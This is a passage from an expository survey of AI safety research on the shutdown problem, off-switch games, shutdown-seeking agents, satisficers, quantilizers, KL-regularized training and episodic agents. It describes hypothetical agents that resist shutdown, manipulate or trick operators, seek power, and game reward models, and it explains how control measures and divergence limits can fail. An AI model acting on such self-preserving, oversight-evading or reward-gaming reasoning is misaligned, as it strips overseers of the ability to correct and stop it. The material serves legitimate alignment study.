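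Soares and colleagues thought a different calculation might solve the coin problem, one based on what the agent would have earned without a press rather than on what an unpressed button implies about the coin. They saw no easy fix for the missing brake, because it follows from the balancing that makes the agent indifferent. Armstrong's own version avoids that failure, but its agent acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad bets.

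### Why useful agents care about the button

Soares and colleagues' results apply to agents that maximize expected utility, which many real systems may not do. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves a result for a wider class of agents. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance of a press.

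Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options stays the same when other options become available.
- Its preferences are consistent, so that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It looks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
- It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it would also prefer a better chance of the first.
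- It doesn't mind when probability moves between outcomes it considers equally good.
- It doesn't care about interfering with the button as such, only about what follows.

From these he proves that an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what follows a press.

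For example, a research agent might expect to discover ten facts if it keeps running and four if someone shuts it down. Suppose the chance that someone presses the shutdown button is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The agent then expects 7 facts from leaving the button alone, 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 from trying to prevent a press and 4.6 from trying to cause one, so it tries to prevent a press. The proof doesn't use averages, because the order of the three choices follows from the assumption about better chances.

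An agent with no preference between the two futures would have no such motive. Thornley's second theorem shows why this is hard to arrange. It also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. Thornley compares short runs with long runs, in each of which an agent discovers between zero and five facts. If three facts in a short run are exactly as good as two in a long run, then four in a short run must be better than two in a long one. Each run can therefore be exactly as good as at most one run of the other length, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

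According to Thornley's third theorem, more patient agents, meaning those more willing to accept less now for more later, will give up more to prevent shutdown. A useful research agent, for example, should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. If it also considers a day of running without discoveries no better than being off, it will give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown that would lose it tomorrow's 101. An impatient agent would be safer but less useful, and Thornley says that the approach depends on whether people can ensure that tampering with the button requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

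Designers could also try to train the agent to dislike tampering, which would violate the sixth assumption. Thornley doubts that they could know whether the training had worked. Because of the nearest unblocked neighbor problem, an agent that learns not to block the button might still build a decoy. Its dislike might also be too weak to deter it when it meets an unusually good opportunity. Soares and colleagues objected to penalties for tampering because the agent would still be looking for ways around them. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

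The theorems apply only to agents that can interfere with their own shutdown. MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, does not know that people can switch it off and could do nothing about it. An agent that designs new biotechnology would be much more likely to know that people can switch it off and to be able to interfere.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described an off-switch game in which an agent has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The agent is a robot that wants whatever its human wants but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

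Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 points to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately gives an expected 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, and switching off gives 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows her own wishes will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, which gives an expected 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. Waiting gives 4 points more than acting immediately because the human's decision depends on whether the plan is good, which the robot doesn't know.

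The gain disappears if the human makes too many mistakes. With the numbers above, the robot does better to wait only if she chooses wrongly less than 40% of the time. In general, when the stakes are equal on both sides, her error rate must be below the probability that the plan is bad. This deference therefore weakens as the robot learns. Once it is 99% sure that its plan is good, it will wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time.

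Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an AI has learned everything it can about its goal, it learns nothing new from its makers' objections and has no further reason to obey them. The AI may still be wrong if its makers gave it the wrong method for learning the goal, because it is uncertain about the goal only within the limits they set. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to be. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

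*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when those limits contain a programming error. In its example, an AI chooses between a safe plan worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value is right. There is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function contains a sign error that makes a loss of 50 look like a gain of 54. The faulty AI takes the risky plan whatever the human tells it. It therefore loses 50 points in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the best possible gain of 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it.

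In Carey's next version, programmers hard-code the AI to shut down on command. The human orders the safe plan and then a shutdown. A sound AI follows the first order and scores 1 point, while a faulty one ignores the first order but obeys the second and scores 0. The average is 0.9, so the hard-coded shutdown works. But if a faulty AI can act in a way that leaves nobody able to give it the shutdown command, it will, and the average is negative again.

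Carey also tries a simple form of indifference, in which the AI gets the same reward for shutting down as it would have got from that point on. This works if the detour leaves the AI slightly worse off than the direct route. If the detour brings a slight gain, for instance because the AI can reuse the switch's parts, the AI takes it. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, verified piece of code and not on the AI's whole model of human wishes being correct, since people want the switch for cases where that model is wrong.

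The philosopher Sven Neth raised two more problems in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), both of which could arise without a programming error. The robot waits because it values what it would learn, but an AI might not value learning. Even if it does, it may not be certain that the human's decision will reveal what she really wants.

The original game also assumes that the human can see everything relevant to her decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Andrew Garber and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption, so the AI and the human may each know something the other does not. It finds that even when the AI shares the goal of a perfectly rational human, it should sometimes avoid shutdown to serve that goal. If the AI always deferred to her, she would sometimes stop a good plan because she lacked the AI's information. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information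 can even make the AI defer less. This matters for a pivotal act because the operators would want the AI for what it knows and they don't.

Thornley's agent can also leave the decision to people, but his model doesn't include the agent's uncertainty about what they want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects the two models by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human. The paper requires that blocking the switch always be a worse choice when the human wants a shutdown.

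### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley gets around his own theorems by giving up complete preferences. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's whole run, from start to shutdown. A POST-agent can have any preferences between runs of equal length, but none between runs of different lengths.

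Lacking a preference between a short run and a long run differs from considering them equally good. If an agent considered them equally good, adding one paperclip to the long run would make the agent prefer it. A POST-agent still lacks a preference after any improvement, however large. Thornley defines a lack of preference by behavior, as choosing between the two at random.

Thornley gets from this condition to safe behavior by assuming that an agent with no preference among several results won't give up anything to make one of them more likely than another. In his example, an ice cream shop spins a wheel to decide which free flavor a customer gets, and a customer with no favorite won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel. Likewise, a POST-agent won't give up anything to change how long it is likely to run, so it won't resist shutdown if resisting always requires giving something up.

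Thornley tests the reasoning on an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of a one-step run with one paperclip and a 10% chance of a two-step run with three. Resisting reverses the two probabilities but costs one paperclip in either case:

| | Short run | Long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
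| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average resists shutdown. A POST-agent compares the two choices separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the trajectory is short, and 3 instead of 2 if it is long, so it allows shutdown even though its goal is as bad as the broom's. Thornley also argues that such an agent will act like an ordinary maximizer that is certain it cannot affect its chance of shutdown at any moment.

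This kind of comparison can lead to foolish choices. Thornley mentions a case in which a shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether or not the windshield gets smashed, the driver would rather have kept the $10, but paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley replies that the driver prefers a whole windshield to a broken one, whereas a POST-agent doesn't prefer a long run to a short one. This makes the agent consistent, but it also means the agent won't protect itself against accidental breakdowns. The resulting loss of performance is part of the proposal's tradeoff between safety and performance.

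Yudkowsky's example of a traveler who pays to go around in a circle suggests another objection. Agents with incomplete preferences can also end up paying for something they could have had for free, and they might complete their preferences to avoid this. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call this irrational, but an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can do it.

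The step from random choices in training to reliable choices in the world is more doubtful. An agent that chooses at random between short and long runs might also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent outside the laboratory never faces a choice between two fixed lengths. Every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, and POST allows preferences between options of that kind. But this means that POST by itself doesn't rule out anything the agent might do in the world. The safe behavior comes from the ice cream assumption, which requires what the agent learns from simple choices to generalize to complicated ones. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach this, because an agent that pays for things its user doesn't care about is wasting the user's money, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

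POST also gives an agent no reason to repair a broken off switch, a gap that Soares and colleagues would recognize, because the agent won't sacrifice anything to make its run shorter or longer. The proof also doesn't cover resistance that requires no sacrifice. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defense, in case developers fail both to give an AI the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

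### Agents that want to be shut down

A more drastic proposal is consistent with Thornley's theorem and makes use of it. If an agent will always try to bring about the future it prefers, its developers could make it prefer shutdown. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that developers might be able to train this goal into an AI with reinforcement learning, and that it would avoid some of the dangers of instrumental convergence. They also argue that the goal would act as a tripwire, because an AI with dangerous new abilities would use them to switch itself off.

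An AI whose goal is to be shut down would do useful work only because it can't reach the switch by itself. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) suggests two ways to get that work. The makers can give the AI a second goal to pursue if it fails to shut itself down, or they can promise to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job. Conitzer would place the AI inside two barriers, with a simple shutdown button between them. The outer barrier is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI through. For example, the makers could tell the AI about a public web page that shuts it down as soon as anyone visits. If the AI ever gained free access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages for it, that page would be its quickest route to shutdown.

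The main worry is how the AI would bring about its shutdown. It might blow up the world, or first build other AIs to make sure it stays off. It might also delay shutting down while it rearranges the world to improve its chances. Soares and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which an agent does harm so that somebody will press the button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem, and Conitzer's inner barrier is meant to make the harmless route the easiest. Conitzer still worries that an AI that thinks about other AIs in its position might help them shut down before shutting itself down, expecting that similar AIs would do the same for it.

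Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI. The proof requires four assumptions. First, for every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to get through the inner barrier. Second, developers test an AI with abilities between those two levels before building a more powerful one. Third, that AI immediately presses the button. Fourth, the developers then stop building stronger AIs. Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and offers the proof mainly to show where the method could fail. The fourth may be the hardest to guarantee, since a company whose AI keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner barrier.

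The method is self-defeating for a pivotal act. An AI that can invent new biotechnology should also be able to get through the inner barrier, so it would press the button instead of doing the job. Its makers could keep the button out of reach until the AI finished the job, but it would then have a strong reason to frighten or trick them into shutting it down early. The method works better as a tripwire for a weaker system that is supposed to stay weak.

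### What changes when someone asks

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), David Thorstad accepts Thornley's proof but denies that it supports fears of a catastrophe. He argues that the relevant question is whether an AI would keep going after people had asked it to stop, in circumstances where continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. He compares Thornley's agent to his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it if left alone, but prefers to drop it when told to. The theorem describes the first preference, but people who worry about shutdown need to know about the second.

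A shutdown request could change an AI's choice in two ways. It is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, so the AI should expect worse results from continuing to run. It also gives an AI that cares about human wishes a new reason to stop. Interfering with the shutdown button after such a request is therefore different from interfering with it when nobody has mentioned it. An AI that cares about human wishes would violate Thornley's sixth assumption without any special training about buttons. Thorstad grants that an AI will not always do what people want, but suggests that it could disobey without seriously harming anyone.

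The argument from evidence repeats the reasoning of the off-switch game, as Thorstad acknowledges, so it has the same weaknesses. Carey's faulty AI, for example, learns nothing from the request. The argument from respect for human wishes is stronger, but it fits an AI that has absorbed a wide range of human concerns better than it fits Yudkowsky's genie. The genie's makers deliberately give it no full description of what people value and discourage it from modeling their minds, so the argument applies poorly to it. An agent that expects a request it would dislike might also disable the button before anyone makes the request.

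Thorstad's second target is a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) about agents in unfamiliar situations. They assume that training determines how an agent behaves in the situations it has met but doesn't determine its rewards elsewhere, and that every reward function that fits the training is equally likely. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or move to other unfamiliar states. If a reward function favors shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state to which the agent can always return produces a new function that fits the training equally well. A sufficiently patient agent that follows the new function will avoid shutdown. In the simplest case, with nine other states where the agent could stay forever, the probability that shutdown has the highest reward is only one in ten.

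Thorstad rejects the assumption that training places no constraint on behavior in situations it didn't cover. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake and could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. The number of bad options hardly affects the chance that a decent person walks away, even one who has never seen an albino snake. Current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. In his paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad made a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which Krakovna and Kramár build. He argued that we can infer little about what an agent will do with the values it has from what it would do under most rearrangements of them.

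This objection is convincing against the claim that trained agents will probably resist shutdown, because counting reward functions doesn't give the probability of resistance if training favors some of them. But the theorem still supports the weaker point that good behavior in training is compatible with bad behavior elsewhere, and that only knowledge of how a system generalizes can rule out the bad behavior. Copying a strawberry cell by cell is much further from anything an AI has practiced than an albino snake is from a garden snake.

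### One task with a known end

Most of these theorems concern agents that might run indefinitely. A task with a known end removes some of the incentive to resist shutdown. Once nothing can change the agent's score, it has no preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed, and Thornley's first theorem no longer predicts that it will interfere. The broom never reaches that point because it is never quite certain that the cauldron is full. To reach it, an agent would have to treat an adequate result as final, which is a problem of limited optimization.

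The theorems apply fully until the task ends. Operators are most likely to press the shutdown button halfway through, when they see something go wrong, and at that point the agent prefers to finish. A short task does require less patience. An AI that works for one day doesn't need to care about next year, so its makers could have it steeply discount rewards that come after that day. But it still has to accept losses in the morning for results in the evening, and it may spend part of the morning guarding against a shutdown at noon.

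*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves a more encouraging result for an agent that reliably shuts down at the end of its task in tests. If every nearly optimal way of acting in the test setting leads to shutdown within N steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar setting, an agent that acts even closer to the optimum will shut down within N + 1 steps on average. The one exception, which the paper calls playing dead, occurs when the new setting contains a state that closely resembles shutdown but allows the agent to leave again. Even a tiny change can then produce an agent that never shuts down.

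Applying the theorem requires knowing the reward function the agent is really pursuing and measuring how similar the two settings are. An agent also counts as safe under the theorem if it eventually shuts down, even if it ignores or manipulates its operators before then. The theorem therefore suits an agent that should switch itself off at a set time better than one that people may need to interrupt. Gunter and colleagues have a similar result for systems such as language models, which may have no known reward function. Their result limits how quickly the chance of failing to shut down can grow as the inputs move away from those in the tests.

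A known task also makes it easier to decide what shutting down should mean. Soares and colleagues point out that an AI in the middle of constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machines at once. If it first took down everything it had started, parts of it would have to run for hours or days after the shutdown command. Nobody can prepare for every such case in a system with open-ended duties, but the operators of a single task can choose a safe stopping point for each stage beforehand, though only for the stages they foresee.

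## Theorems about limited optimization

As the cauldron example showed, a modest goal does not make an agent stop once the result is adequate. An impact penalty doesn't limit its effort either. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues point out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a system with such a penalty might use every resource and trick it has to keep bystanders from noticing what it does.

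Many of the systems Taylor and colleagues knew of optimized mildly only because they were weak. Game programmers sometimes limit how far ahead a chess program searches so that people can enjoy playing against it, which works because the programmers know which search to limit. Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out that a general AI doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers couldn't build them at different strengths. Gaining more power also helps with almost any task, so the designers would have to remove the incentive to gain it in many places. The theorems concern a different approach, which is to change the rule an agent uses to choose among its plans.

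### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. It would work well if it always found easy plans before extreme ones. But Taylor and colleagues note that if its operators ask for at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that the plan of becoming a maximizer will meet a satisficer's threshold particularly often. A maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the expected score is at least as high with a maximizer in charge. If a satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may also be a much simpler way to reach its threshold than working out a complicated plan.

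A reader supplied an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is too few. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so she rewrites herself. Another reader replied that an agent that chooses a whole strategy in advance and sticks to it would not need to rewrite itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximizer anyway.

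Armstrong's title is stronger than his argument supports. Several readers pointed out that a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no reason to change. He answered that it has no reason to stay as it is either, because both choices meet the threshold. The definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent picks, so the agent's safety depends on how it searches and breaks ties.

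Attempts to tighten the definition cause other problems. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 expected paperclips would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 of them, because the expected number is 10. Capping the score at 9 paperclips makes that gamble nearly worthless, but an agent that maximizes a capped score would again check its work forever. Armstrong also considered requiring that the expected score never fall below the threshold again. He concluded that the agent would then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no new evidence could lower its expected score.

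### Which decision rules tend toward power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more general result. In its main illustration, Pac-Man can die immediately, or stay alive and eat either a cherry or an apple. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer stays alive in four of the six. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to stay alive in two and has a 50% chance of survival in each of the other four.

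On average, then, both agents survive two-thirds of the time. So does an agent that picks the worst outcome, or one that picks at random. By symmetry, a rule that uses no information except the scores chooses each outcome equally often over all six assignments, and two of the three outcomes require survival. If survival led to 99 outcomes and death to one, these agents would survive 99% of the time.

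Turner and Tadepalli prove a version for much larger problems. If one set of options contains n copies of another, at least n times as many reassignments of the scores favor the larger set as favor the smaller. Staying alive and gaining resources usually keep more options open, so most reassignments favor them. The result covers maximizing, minimizing, satisficing, taking the best of k random options, and choosing at random from the top fraction of options when all options start out equally likely.

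The theorem is about the whole range of possible goals, so it gives no probability that an AI trained for a particular job will seek power. Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions also applies here. The theorem also requires that changing the rewards can redirect the agent. Turner and Tadepalli use the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge to show how this depends on the agent's ability. An early learning program never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have sent it elsewhere. A program that explores the whole level can be redirected almost anywhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally make agents easier to redirect.

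A rule based only on expected scores can't treat seizing a laboratory differently from renting one if both have the same expected score. Optimizing less strongly doesn't solve this by itself. A designer who wants limited optimization also needs to give the rule some other information about which actions are normal.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that uses this kind of information, which she called quantilization. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It then works in three steps:

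1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Go down the ranking until the actions on the list have a total probability of q under the trusted distribution.
3. Pick one action from the list at random, keeping their relative probabilities.

At q = 1, the agent imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, but only over actions that have nonzero probability under that distribution.

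Suppose a stock trader would choose among 1,000 plans with equal probability. The most profitable plan would crash the market, which the utility function doesn't account for. The trader has a 0.1% chance of picking that plan, while a maximizer is certain to pick it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it has a 1% chance, ten times the trader's.

The factor of ten is a general limit. Write T(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Every action on the list has had its probability divided by q and every other action has a probability of zero, so

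Q(a) ≤ T(a) / q for every action a

Now let c(a) be any cost that the designers forgot to include, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under T

The bound holds even if the designers don't know what the cost is and the most harmful actions are exactly those that score best.

A quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility of any rule with the same guarantee. If a rule gave some action more than 1/q times its trusted probability, a cost that fell only on that action would break the bound. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within this limit by giving the best actions as much probability as the limit allows. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, notes that an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for unusual actions has no such guarantee, because it tends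 to settle on one fixed action, which may have an unlimited hidden cost.

Quantilization also offers an answer to Armstrong's argument. Building a maximizer is a good way to satisfice, but it is a good way to quantilize only if building one is reasonably likely under the trusted distribution. People rarely hand their decisions to a superintelligent maximizer, so a quantilizer based on human behavior would rarely do so either.

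The guarantee assumes that the forgotten effects are all costs. If ordinary actions also have large hidden benefits, a quantilizer may lose the benefits and keep the costs. For example, most things people do could have large effects on the distant future, some good and some bad, which roughly cancel out. The bound then multiplies an expected cost that is already enormous, and nothing ensures that the benefits will still offset it. Carey concludes that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. He thinks some realistic tasks might satisfy Taylor's assumption, but that experiments were needed to find out.

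### The price of difficulty

The bound is most useful when the trusted distribution already has a fair chance of success. Let p be the probability that an action drawn from it does the job. The quantilizer can raise the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1/q, so its own chance of success is at most p/q. To succeed at least half the time it needs

p/q ≥ 1/2, and therefore q ≤ 2p

The bound on expected cost is then at least 1/(2p) times the cost under the trusted distribution:

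| Chance of success under the trusted distribution | Largest q that allows 50% success | Factor by which expected cost may rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.000002 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.000000002 | 500 million |

Whether a factor of 500 million is acceptable depends on d, the probability that an action drawn from the trusted distribution causes a catastrophe. The quantilizer's risk can be as high as d/(2p). Keeping that below 1% requires p, the probability that such an action does the job, to be more than fifty times d. Even Yudkowsky's lenient standard, a risk below 50%, requires successes to be more common than catastrophes.

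This condition is easy to meet for everyday work, because people often succeed at it and almost never cause disasters. It is much harder to meet for a pivotal act. A plan picked at random from those that biologists might try next week probably has far less than a one-in-a-billion chance of copying a strawberry cell by cell. Plans that succeed may also rely on unusually powerful technology, which some of the dangerous plans will use too. Taylor and colleagues call this the main problem with quantilizers, because the designers need a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% will probably do the job.

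A quantilizer can also be impractical to run. The obvious method is to draw many actions and pick from the best, but at q = 0.000000002 an agent would have to draw about 500 million actions to find one that qualifies. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a design people could build.

### Many small choices

The bound weakens over a long task if the agent chooses separately at each step. Each choice can raise the probability of an action by a factor of 1/q, so a particular sequence of n actions can become (1/q)^n times as likely. If the agent chooses from the best tenth of actions at each step (q = 0.1), nine steps allow a factor of one billion. Mild optimization at each step can therefore add up to very strong optimization over the whole task.

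A quantilizer that ranks complete plans and chooses only once multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/q. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, wants a high total, and has q = 0.125. If it chooses each number separately, both are always above 0.875, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times. If it chooses the pair as a whole, it can pick any pair with a total of at least 1.5, which would come up by chance once in eight times. If all the hidden cost falls on pairs in which both numbers are above 0.875, separate choices multiply the expected cost by 64, while a single choice multiplies it by at most 8.

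If the hidden cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its steps, choosing each step separately also keeps the factor at 1/q. But that assumption can fail badly. For example, a program might buy or sell one share every minute while a computer elsewhere records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the result as software. No single trade does any harm, but one particular sequence of trades would launch a dangerous AI. An agent that made mild choices independently would be very unlikely to produce that sequence, but one that steered toward it could produce it without ever making a trade more than twice as likely as a coin flip would.

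A drawback of ranking complete plans is that the agent has to predict what each plan will do. Splitting a difficult task into steps doesn't remove the need for strong optimization either. If success has a one-in-a-billion chance under the trusted distribution, the choices must together raise that chance by a factor of at least 500 million to reach 50%. With nine equal steps, that means choosing from about the best 11% of options at each step.

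### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models use a related method. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty if it moves too far from the first version, the reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(new, reference) = sum over actions of new(a) × log[new(a) / reference(a)]

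Ignoring ties, a quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action on its list by 1/q, so its KL divergence from the trusted distribution is log(1/q). At q = 0.000000002, this is about 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

But a KL limit is a weaker safeguard than a quantilizer with the same divergence, because it restricts an average over actions instead of each action. Suppose a catastrophic action has a probability of one in 10 billion under the reference model. A quantilizer with a divergence of 20 nats can raise that probability to at most 5%. An agent restricted only by a KL limit of 20 nats could raise it to about 88%.

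The difference is especially large if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the reference model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving an answer whose reward exceeds its real quality by at least a million points. A new policy could raise that probability to one in 100,000 and otherwise copy the reference model. Its average reward would rise by at least 10 points, for a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats, although almost all of its answers would be no better than before. If the probability of an error of size x fell off exponentially, as e^(−x), the same 10-point rise would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

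A more basic objection is that the reference model only imitates the people its designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to the imitator and still be arbitrarily far from the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but a good imitator gives it a 1% chance because it can't rule the action out. An agent that also takes the action 1% of the time hasn't moved away from the imitator at all.

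Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behavior and gives shorter explanations more weight. For any such explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts that people will act like reward maximizers. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two. If the second explanation takes only 20 more bits to describe, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight, and an agent that follows it diverges from the imitator by a total of about 14 nats. This total does not grow with time, so the agent can then maximize reward indefinitely, however safely the people behaved.

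More training data hardly helps. As data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, since they keep encountering new road conditions even after enormous amounts of driving. A pivotal act is itself unprecedented, so an agent that carries one out would be certain to meet an unprecedented event.

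No real system reasons like the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral served as both the student and the reference model. With a total budget of 20 nats for a conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the reward model rated as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its budget to start the silence and very little to maintain it. In comparisons by an older OpenAI model, the original Mixtral teacher beat the trained one 89% of the time.

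The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a moderate budget to switch to some simple behavior that people would hardly ever show. But a silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the test doesn't show that dangerous plans are simple enough to be reached the same way. It does show that developers should limit the divergence of a whole run, since the average per word can be small even when there is one large change at the beginning. A quantilizer whose trusted distribution comes from an imitator has the same weakness, because the factor 1/q applies to whatever probability the imitator gives a catastrophe, even if real people would never cause one.

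Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is in the set, the imitator is no more likely than the people to take any given action, so a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people. The designers can make it as unlikely as they like that the true explanation ever drops out of the set.

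In the long run, the imitator asks for help less and less. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove that its total divergence from its human demonstrator over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step shrinks. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and a single unprecedented task gives it little time to learn. The plausible explanations of the demonstrator's behavior will disagree most about steps that no person has ever taken, so the imitator will ask for help where its operators don't know the answer.

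### An agent that cares only about the current episode

Another way to limit optimization is to restrict the period over which the agent seeks reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an AI that works in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the AI chooses its actions only to increase its reward for that episode. By the time anything it has said can affect the outside world, those rewards are fixed, so it gains nothing from power outside the room.

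The AI might still be wrong about what it is being rewarded for. Its reward is a number in a computer's memory, and it might expect somebody to change that number after the operator leaves. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into helping bring this about. If nobody has tampered with the memory before, the AI's experience fits this belief as well as it fits the truth.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore make the AI favor models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens only needs to track the room. They prove that a strong enough preference for such low-memory models brings the probability that the AI eventually settles permanently on harmless models arbitrarily close to 1. They also prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes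 chooses its actions while it learns.

The safety result assumes that every sufficiently accurate but harmful model needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is thin. Among programs that scored above the median on a public set of test environments, memory use rose with the size of the environment. The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that the AI considers a true model of the world from the start, which makes the algorithm completely impractical to run.

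A bigger problem for a single high-stakes task is that the theorem only guarantees that the AI is safe eventually. It gives no number of episodes after which this holds, and the crucial episode may come before that point. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter expect the AI to learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

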